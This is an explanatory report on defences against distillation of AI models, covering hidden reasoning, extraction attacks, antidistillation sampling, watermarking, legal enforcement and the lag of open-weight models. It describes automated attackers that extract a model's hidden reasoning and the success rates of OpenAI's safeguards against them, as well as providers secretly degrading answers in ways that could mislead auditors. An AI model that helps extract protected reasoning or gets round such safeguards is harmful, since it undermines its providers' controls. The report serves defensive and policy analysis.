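The large providers give customers a summary instead of the protected reasoning. The summary shows roughly how the model reached its answer but doesn't let customers check every step. Javaheri and colleagues mention that summaries also reportedly stop a model from revealing passwords and other secrets that appear in its reasoning.

A copier can try to reconstruct the missing steps. Javaheri and colleagues gave the summaries and answers to a small, freely available model with 3 billion parameters, which wrote out full solutions without any special training. The solutions only needed enough correct steps to help a student model with problems it couldn't yet solve, so they didn't have to match the hidden reasoning.

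The first test of this used an open teacher model, so that the reconstructed solutions could be compared with the real reasoning. After fine-tuning, the student trained on reconstructions did worse than the one trained on the real reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the two scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests. The commercial models gave similar results (see the section on copying from answers).

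Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably won't work if it leaves enough information to reconstruct approximate reasoning. A provider could remove more, but an honest customer often needs the same information as a copier. A mathematician who asks for a proof can't use one with half the steps missing, and someone repairing a memory error needs to know which input triggers it.

Hiding reasoning still makes copying more expensive, because the copier has to process every answer and then pay for reinforcement learning. A rival laboratory would probably do the reinforcement learning anyway, so the extra cost matters more to a hobbyist.

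### OpenAI's tests of protected reasoning

A copier may also try to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning word for word. In summer 2026, independent researchers reported a weakness that allowed this at several major providers, and OpenAI confirmed the weakness.

OpenAI has since strengthened its defences. According to OKdiario, it trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, while still explaining their answers to ordinary questions. Classifiers check requests and outputs, including what the model sends to other software tools. The API ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older, less protected models can no longer read that reasoning.

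OpenAI tested the result with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. OKdiario reports that OpenAI used six attacker models. Some attacks tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, and others targeted the request in progress.

| Reasoning under attack | Average success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Average success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
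|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement is large, though somewhat smaller than the headline drop from 54.0% to 0.2% suggests, because an attacker will use whichever request works best. The highest success rate was 54.0%, with the earlier request, and is now 0.9%, with the current one. That is a 60-fold drop, whereas the headline figures imply a 270-fold drop.

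If each rate is the chance that a single request succeeds, a copier who wanted 1,000 reasoning traces, the number of examples in the *s1* experiment, would once have needed about 1,900 requests and would now need about 111,000. The largest campaigns in the previous section involved far more requests than that, but 111,000 obvious extraction attempts should be much easier to notice than the same number of programming questions.

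OpenAI ran the test on its own models, with attackers it chose. One of the six attackers may have done much better than the average, and skilled people may find methods that automated attackers miss. The model and its safeguards changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each defence contributed. The success rates don't measure how often the new safeguards refuse honest customers.

The test also does not show how much a student could learn from the visible answers. An assessor would have to measure this with the student experiments described earlier.

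Anthropic reports a similar improvement using a different measure. According to IBTimes UK, the company said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. A 99% cut to Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would still leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train the student models it distilled from R1.

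Anonymous sources in the same article say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences were then looser. This is unconfirmed but plausible. When several companies sell models of similar ability, a defence at one may only shift copying to another.

### Text that teaches a student less

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible but change the model's choice of words so that the text is bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this while keeping the answers useful to readers.

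The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. It also chooses a test of the skill it wants to protect. The proxy's loss on this test, ℓ, is higher when the proxy does worse. For every token *x* that the teacher might write next, the provider wants to know how the loss would change if the proxy took one small training step on that token:

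Δ(*x*) = ℓ(θ_P + η∇log *p*(*x*; θ_P)) − ℓ(θ_P)

Here θ_P stands for the proxy's weights, and η is the step size. The term ∇log *p*(*x*; θ_P) is the change in the weights that would make the proxy more likely to write *x*. A positive Δ means training on *x* would make the proxy worse at the test.

Calculating Δ separately for 100,000 possible tokens would be far too slow, because each one needs its own training step and its own run of the test. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For very small steps, Δ(*x*)/η equals the inner product of two gradients, one for the test loss and one for the token's log-probability. An inner product is the same in either order, so the provider can shift the proxy's weights once, in the direction that makes it worse at the test, and then compare the two versions of the proxy:

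Δ̂(*x*) = [log *p*(*x*; θ_P + ε∇ℓ) − log *p*(*x*; θ_P)] / ε

The number ε is a small step size. The score is high for tokens to which the damaged proxy gives a higher probability than the original proxy does. Running each proxy once is enough to score every possible token.

The teacher then chooses its next token with probability

*P*(*x*) = (1/*Z*) · exp(log *p*(*x*; θ_T)/τ + λΔ̂(*x*))

where θ_T is the teacher's weights, τ is the temperature and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The provider sets the strength of the defence with λ. In the invented example, suppose the temperature is 1 and the scores are −0.5 for "pointer", 1 for "value" and 0.5 for "byte".

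| Strength | "pointer" | "value" | "byte" |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (no defence) | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| λ = 0.5 | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| λ = 1 | 37% | 61% | 2% |

At the highest strength, the model usually writes its second choice of token. That may do no harm in one sentence, but a reasoning trace contains thousands of tokens, and a few poor choices can lead to a wrong answer.

Savani and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The proxy and the student each had 3 billion parameters but came from different model families, so the defence didn't depend on guessing the copier's model. The teacher could still get 70% of its answers right while training on its text made the student worse. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature instead, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% to do the same damage.

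*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that, when defences were applied at moderate strengths, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a drop of about 40% in the student's. This is a better trade-off than raising the temperature, but a provider would have trouble persuading customers to accept it. If the invented model lost a fifth of its ability, vetted organisations would find 56% of flaws with it instead of 70%.

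The student's loss may also be temporary. Javaheri and colleagues trained a small student on text from teachers using this defence, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

| Strength of defence | Relative drop in the teacher's performance | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as a student trained on ordinary text |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as a student trained on ordinary text |
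| High | 86% | Still worse |

Text from the low and mild settings was still useful for training, since these students did better than one that had received only reinforcement learning. The high setting worked because it made the teacher so bad that students could learn little from it. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

Several later methods try to protect answers with less loss of usefulness. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) observes that stronger protection often makes answers less accurate and their language less natural. Its method edits the reasoning to make the presentation more complicated, which is meant to distract a student model from the main argument. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) trains a small addition to the teacher that adjusts its logits, with a rule for cases where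 protecting the text conflicts with keeping it useful.

The copier may notice something wrong with the text. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore aims to make the altered reasoning harder to spot, and reports that student models trained on it still do worse. A simpler option for a copier who can check answers is to discard every trace that ends in a wrong one. This removes the most damaging examples but leaves those that reach the right answer through poor reasoning.

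*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that rewritten reasoning hurt stronger students more, perhaps because they learned the faulty patterns better. If this also holds for very large models, the defence could work best against rival laboratories, which have the strongest students. But those laboratories also do the most reinforcement learning, and in September Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had continued its tests through that stage.

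This matters less to providers that already hide their models' reasoning, because a copier sees only the summary and the answer. When the answer contains code that a customer will run, the provider can change little in it without causing harm.

### Marking answers so that a copy can be recognised

Marking doesn't prevent copying, but it can help a provider discover it afterwards. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two lists, usually called green and red. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

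*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The result is the number of standard deviations between the count and what chance would produce.

A student that trains on watermarked text can pick up the preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity, because the text contaminates models fine-tuned on it. The paper found that the traces can be used to detect, with high confidence, that a model was fine-tuned on a watermarked model's outputs. Without a watermark, detection was difficult in the most realistic situations.

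A provider can detect even a faint trace if it has enough text. Suppose half of all tokens would be green by chance, and 51% of a suspected student's tokens are green. In 10,000 tokens, *z* is only 2, which a model that wasn't trained on the provider's answers would reach about once in 44 tests. In 100,000 tokens, *z* is 6.3, which such a model would reach less than once in a billion tests. These odds assume that the tokens are independent, so the provider shouldn't count the same phrase many times.

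The hypothetical provider could give each of its 50 vetted organisations a different key. If a suspicious model appeared, the provider could test it against all 50 keys and perhaps find out whose answers the copier had used. The trace would be weaker than with one shared key, because each organisation supplies less text. It would also be weaker in code, where often only one token is correct and the model can't choose a green one.

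A slight preference does little harm to honest customers, but copiers can remove the watermark. Javaheri and colleagues point out that subtle patterns in text often disappear when someone rephrases it. Their method of reconstructing reasoning already has a second model rewrite everything, so a copier using it might remove the watermark without trying to.

A surviving mark also doesn't prove who did the copying, because people publish chatbot answers online and any laboratory that trains on web pages may collect some of them. To show that a company ran a campaign, the provider would need other evidence, such as account records. It would also need access to the suspected model, which is easy to get if the weights are public and impossible if the copier never lets anyone else use the model.

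A fingerprint identifies a model from characteristics it already has, so the provider doesn't need to change the model's answers. The signatures that Finlayson and colleagues found in logits and token rankings depend on a model's last layer. They could help show that someone is running stolen weights under another name, if the suspect's service returns enough of this data. They wouldn't expose a distilled student, because the student has its own last layer.

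### Worse answers for suspects

The defences described so far affect every customer, but a provider can instead change its answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation, as the September advisory recommends. Help Net Security lists the milder options: varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, presenting correct information through different reasoning, and making the style inconsistent. The provider can also send these accounts' requests to a weaker model without telling them. Once it has confirmed that an account is being used for malicious distillation, it can alter the answers themselves, also without notice.

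Closing a copier's account alerts them immediately, and they open another. If the provider secretly gives them bad answers instead, they may train on those answers for weeks and waste expensive computing time.

There are no public measurements of how well this works. It depends partly on how easily copiers can check the answers they receive. They can easily discard a program that crashes or a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. They can also send the same question from two unrelated accounts and compare the results. Answers from a weaker model are harder to detect, because they can be correct and well written while covering fewer of the difficult cases.

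How much evidence a provider needs before acting matters just as much, and descriptions of the advisory differ on this. The advisory's summary recommends subtly altering responses for "suspected" distillation, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the recommendation is for requests judged malicious with high confidence. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 9,990 honest accounts. All of those customers would get worse answers if the provider acted on every flag, but only about 100 would if it acted only when both accounts in a linked pair were flagged.

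An honest customer who is secretly given a weaker model won't know to complain or switch providers, as they could if their account were closed. In security work, the results could be serious. If the invented model overlooks flaws in a hospital's software because the provider suspects the hospital of copying the model, the staff may believe the software is safe. A provider of such a model should never give deliberately wrong answers about security, however sure it is that a customer is copying the model.

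Altered answers may also reach people who have nothing to do with the copying. In the relays that Anthropic describes, those people would have been Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers.

A provider can avoid much of this by telling customers when it changes the model that answers them. Anthropic already has other models answer requests that Fable blocks, and says so publicly. Copiers would learn that the provider had noticed them, but wrongly flagged customers would know to appeal.

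### What outside auditors lose

Outside researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour need some of the same material that copiers want. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors can't examine a system properly if they can only send questions and read the answers. It calls for access to the model's internal workings, including its weights, and to information about how the developer trained it.

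Hiding a model's reasoning hinders auditors less than hiding its weights, but it still matters. An auditor who sees a safe answer may want to know whether the model first considered a dangerous one or realised it was being tested, and a summary of the reasoning might leave that out.

Secretly altering answers can also mislead safety auditors. An auditor often sends thousands of similar questions about one skill, which is also a warning sign of copying. If the provider responds by switching to a weaker model, the auditor may report that the main model is less dangerous than it is. Help Net Security reports that the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model. But a provider can tell only the researchers it knows about, and some use ordinary accounts so that the company can't treat them differently.

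The usual reply is to give auditors separate access. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards for such access. A provider might let approved auditors read full reasoning on its premises, under contract and with a record of what they open. This would meet much of the auditors' need without showing the reasoning to every customer.

Separate access for auditors has its own weaknesses. The company chooses who may examine it, unless a government or another independent body does so. Copiers may pose as auditors, as they have posed as security researchers. Limiting the number of reasoning traces doesn't fully separate auditors from copiers, because an auditor might reasonably want 1,000 traces, and 1,000 examples were enough to improve the *s1* student considerably. Letting auditors read and analyse traces on the provider's computers is therefore safer than letting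 them download the files.

### Matching the defence to the threat

The invented provider already returns only text and withholds its model's reasoning. It should next test whether attackers can extract that reasoning, and add a watermark to the vetted version if tests show no loss of accuracy. It has little reason to use antidistillation sampling, which would make the model worse at finding flaws for the organisations it is meant to help. If the provider suspects a user of copying the model, openly lowering that user's limit is safer than secretly giving them a weaker model.

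| Defence | Threat it suits | Where it does little | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing probabilities and rankings | Calculating the last layer; having the teacher score a student's attempts | Training on ordinary text | No confidence scores |
| Adding noise to outputs | Revealing individual training records | Copying a skill found in many records | Less accurate outputs |
| Summarising reasoning | Hobbyists who collect traces and only fine-tune | Laboratories that reconstruct reasoning and add reinforcement learning | Harder to check or audit answers |
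| Refusals, classifiers and API limits around hidden reasoning | Attempts to extract it word for word | Learning from visible answers | Possible refusals of honest questions |
| Antidistillation sampling | Copiers who stop after fine-tuning | Copiers who continue with reinforcement learning | Worse answers for everyone |
| Watermarks | Copiers who train on unedited answers and release the student | Rephrased answers; students kept private | Slight changes in wording |
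| Fingerprints based on the last layer | Stolen weights offered under another name | Distilled students | None |
| Weaker or altered answers for suspects | Campaigns confirmed by strong evidence | Undetected accounts; copiers who check answers | Bad answers for wrongly flagged customers, possibly without notice |

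## Enforcing the ban on copying through contracts, law and cooperation

A provider that believes it has found a copier can close the accounts the same day, but winning compensation or stopping the copier from using the answers it already has is much harder. Congress has not yet passed a law on distillation, so a provider has to rely on contract, trade secret and hacking laws, often against a company in China. The US government promised help during 2026, but the main binding rule it had adopted by early December restricts computing power, not the copying of answers.

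### What a contract can do

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing models on the answers their models give. Breach of contract is the simplest claim because the provider only has to show that a customer accepted the terms and broke them. It doesn't have to prove that the answers were secret or that anyone hacked a computer.

In 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from LinkedIn members' profiles, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and through its contractors' use of fake accounts. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment. In 2024 another judge in the same district dismissed a similar case that X had brought against the data-collection company Bright Data. The judge objected that X was using its terms to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users, which is a matter for copyright law.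 Someone accused of copying an AI model's answers might make the same argument.

A contract also binds only those who accepted it. If SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, as Anthropic alleges, it may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

Even a provider that wins may collect very little. Its loss is hard to estimate, because the copier paid for the answers and the lost sales may be years away. Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad, because China and the United States have both signed the New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce awards made in other member countries. But a laboratory that worked through a reseller can deny that it signed any agreement.

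The hypothetical provider can enforce a ban on copying much more easily against its 50 vetted organisations than against the public. It knows who they are and where they keep their money. It can also negotiate a contract that names the permitted users, bans resale, allows audits, sends disputes to arbitration and sets in advance what an organisation must pay for each breach.

### Copyright, trade secrets and hacking

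Copyright is unlikely to help providers stop copying, because they probably don't own their models' answers. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not generally make someone the author of the result, and a federal appeals court confirmed two months later that a copyrighted work needs a human author. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Even a valid copyright would protect the wording of an explanation, not the skill a student model learns from it.

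Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Answers that any customer can buy are hard to call secret. The provider has a stronger claim to protected reasoning, because it withholds that reasoning from customers. American law allows reverse engineering but not lying to obtain a secret, so it could matter a great deal if a copier gave false account details.

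The closest precedent is a lawsuit by Compulife, an American software company, against rivals who had used an automated program to collect millions of insurance quotes from its website. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that a single public quote wasn't secret, but that taking so many could still be misappropriation. An AI provider could make the same argument about a rival that collects its model's answers in bulk. It would still have to show that those answers improved the rival's model, which is the main difficulty with trade-secret claims according to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

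Computer-misuse law may also fail to cover a paying customer who misuses a model's answers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to enter a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant had not broken it when he took money to look up a licence plate, because he was entitled to use the database. A paying customer seems to be in a similar position, but a weaker one once the developer has banned them. In 2016 an appeals court found that Power Ventures had broken the act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses.

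None of these cases involved a model trained on another model's answers, so a provider would have to ask a court to extend them. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, says both federal laws are probably inadequate against industrial-scale copying by state-affiliated actors. 虎嗅网 adds that overseas defendants are hard to pursue.

### Why export controls fit badly

Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. Officials can apply them much more easily to a chip, which has to be physically shipped, than to a paragraph of text that explains a memory error. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not to the models' answers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

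The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology. This doesn't stop the company from using a chatbot through a reseller. Anthropic accused SenseTime and Zhipu of distillation this September. SenseTime has been on the list since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025, both for other reasons.

FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for tougher action, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls because Chinese companies can copy American models instead of training their own. That is partly right, but companies still need chips to train the copy, so chip controls restrict them too, without anyone having to prove that copying took place.

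### What Washington has done

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information about the campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good practice with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo named no company (Defense One, 2026) and imposed no penalty. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) likened the promises to two decades of ineffective American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property.

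The same month, the House select committee on China prepared a report with stronger recommendations. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the committee wanted the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage and to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. It also proposed referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

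The main bill is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced on 15 April, it defines a model extraction attack as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such training.

Critics think the last of them goes too far because companies write their own terms and can change them at any time, so a private contract could decide who faces federal sanctions (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). They want sanctions to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This seems the better test because it would cover the networks of false accounts but not a researcher who misread a clause.

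The bill would require the government to investigate foreign copiers and the foreign resellers who supply them with accounts, and to publish a list of attackers. It would not cover a Californian start-up that copied a model. The President could block the property of those the government identified, but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion because the President can bargain with a penalty he is free to withhold.

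The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 on 22 April, and the bill appears to have gone no further. 虎嗅网 wrote on 10 July that the House had passed it, but nearly three weeks later 何 reported only the committee's approval. Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Just Security had suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland names three measures that congressional leaders have cleared for the defence bill, all of which concern chips or the machines that make them. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

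In October, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have the federal standards institute, NIST, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect three days later, and some operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

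The rule on data centres may do more to slow the accused laboratories than any measure against copying. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Moonshot as saying that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that efforts to stop distillation would have an earlier effect, on the smaller updates between flagship models.

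As far as the public record shows, the government has punished nobody for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that no Chinese open-weight laboratory had been added to the Entity List for it. The department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links the best known, Megaspeed, to alleged chip smuggling.

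### China's answer

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", but Chinese officials took a milder line in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. This account comes from an American official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

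The Chinese position has some merit, because distillation is an ordinary method and the same article says it is not illegal. But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote on 23 July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that amount to theft. The two governments could agree on that principle and still disagree about how it applies in each case.

### Sharing information between providers

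The companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum to stop copiers from moving to a less protected provider. If one provider finds a copier's payment card on 300 false accounts, a second provider that knows about the card can refuse it on the first day.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share such information by April, but Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that they shared little because they were unsure what competition law allows. Exchanging information can violate that law if it helps competitors fix prices or divide customers. Just Security thinks narrow exchanges about account networks and attack methods would probably survive a legal challenge, though cautious company lawyers will slow them down. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, and that Congress then add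 a legal exemption.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a security researcher, that researcher could lose access to every leading model. Providers should therefore exchange the evidence behind a suspicion, with a way to withdraw it, and let each company decide for itself.

### Objections to enforcement

Many people find it hard to sympathise with the laboratories because they trained their models on other people's work without asking. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions pirated books and scraped articles. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The laboratories can reply that the authors' grievance doesn't entitle anyone to open thousands of false accounts.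 This supports their complaint about fraud but not one about copyright, since it is hard to explain why a company may train on an author's book without permission if a rival may not train on a chatbot's answers.

Tom's Hardware also observes that the companies present a threat to their profits as a threat to national security. Both threats can be real. The companies' financial motive doesn't make their accusations false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check. 何 reports a proposal that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the attackers list, which would help.

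Sanctions could also harm the United States. China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the allegations to contain China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would disrupt payments and hosting and create legal problems for American companies whose products use Chinese open-weight models. It recommends starting with the Entity List and giving companies licences and time to adjust. That would limit the damage to American companies, but China could still retaliate.

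Supporters of enforcement have the weakest reply to the objection that it comes too late. Motorola sued the Chinese radio maker Hytera over stolen trade secrets in 2017, and an appeals court largely upheld its victory in 2024. H.R. 8283 allows 210 days for the first report to Congress, which would use up seven of the hypothetical provider's eight months of lead time. No court can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Supporters can answer that a copier must come back for each new model, so a penalty for one campaign may discourage the next, though it would not protect the model already copied.

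### What evidence to keep

H.R. 8283, as introduced, would let officials infer a copier's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of its requests, their concentration on particular skills, the coordination of accounts and any match with a rival model's development. Detection teams already look for much the same signs, so their records could also be used as evidence under the bill, though other remedies need different proof.

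| Remedy | What the provider should keep |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The version of the terms each account accepted, with the date; the requests and answers; evidence of who controlled the account |
| Trade-secret claim | A description of what was secret and how the provider protected it; attempts to extract it; signs that the rival used it |
| Computer-misuse claim | Ban notices, blocked addresses and later attempts to return; the cost of the investigation, since a civil claim usually needs at least $5,000 of loss within a year |
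| Sanctions or the Entity List | Links between the accounts and a named company; a timeline set against that company's releases |
| Warning other providers | Payment, device and network details, without customers' conversations |

Staff should store the original logs where nobody can edit them and work from copies, so a defendant can't plausibly claim someone altered them. They should also write down the innocent explanations they considered and why they rejected them. If a suspected copy of the model appears, they should save its weights, or dated records of its answers, before its owner changes it.

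Routine log deletion can destroy evidence before a provider knows it needs it. Suppose the invented provider deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers a copying campaign six weeks after it began. The logs from the first 12 days, which may show how the copier got in, are already gone. The provider should preserve an account's logs as soon as its detector flags the account, and delete them on the normal schedule if staff clear the customer.

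## Estimating when others will build the same capability

Restricting access to a model can fail to contain a capability even if nobody steals or copies the model, because another developer can train one with the same ability. In 2026 tests, the best downloadable models matched the hacking skills of closed models released about four to seven months earlier. The delay may be longer after an unusually large advance, and it also depends on the starting date used to measure it.

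### Three restrictions that others overtook

OpenAI limited access to each of the models in the first column. Other developers then built something comparable without its weights.

| Restricted model | Announced | Comparable model elsewhere | Delay | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | About $43,000 for OpenAI, $50,000 for the replication |
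| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 (private); OPT-175B, May 2022 (weights shared) | 7 and 23 months | At least $4.6 million for GPT-3 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ months | Undisclosed for DALL-E 2, about $600,000 for Stable Diffusion |

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, a model that writes text, for spam and misinformation. So it first published only the smallest of four versions, then released a larger one every few months. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that releasing the models in stages gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits as they grew.

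Two master's students at Brown University replicated the largest version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, they had never worked on language models before. OpenAI had published the model's design, a description of its training text and the program that splits text into tokens, but few details of how it had cleaned the text. The students collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and adapted the code of a similar model called Grover. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the texts they tried.

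The students hadn't found a cheaper method. They estimated their cost at $50,000, slightly more than the $43,000 that gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) gives for OpenAI, and Google provided computing for the project. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by then OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without a release. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The next largest version, which was already public, scored 6.72, so withholding the largest one had protected very little.

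GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI's paper described its design and training data, and showed that a model of this size could pick up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. OpenAI kept the weights and training code private. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but 23 months passed before Meta completed and shared a deliberate replication, OPT-175B. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, set out to replicate GPT-3 but reached only 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The missing code was probably a minor obstacle for Meta. Few organisations had both the computing power and the engineers to train a model that big.

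OpenAI explained in a paper how DALL-E 2, its model for turning text into pictures, built on CLIP, an earlier model that matches pictures to captions. OpenAI had already released CLIP's weights, and the developers of Stable Diffusion used CLIP to interpret users' prompts. But Stable Diffusion's central method came from German university researchers, who had published it four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. So a rival could have built Stable Diffusion even if OpenAI had published nothing about DALL-E 2.

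Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted version before releasing the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The official release followed in August, while DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list, and anyone with a good graphics card could then generate images that OpenAI's rules prohibited.

The delay seems to have depended more on money and engineering than on secrecy, though three cases can't establish a rule. The two models that cost less than $1 million to match had public equivalents within six months, while a public equivalent of GPT-3 took almost two years. Frontier models now cost far more, but several rival laboratories can afford to train them.

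### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index.

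The estimated lag depends on how Epoch defined "significantly". Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. That is above GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in mid-November and scored 153.5. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

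The invented provider should pay more attention to measurements of hacking skill. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper used a set of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. It also used a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

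Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

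In the newest measurement, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Epoch's cyber index uses about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models build exploits.

| Who measured it | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, from January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on scores alone) |
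| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

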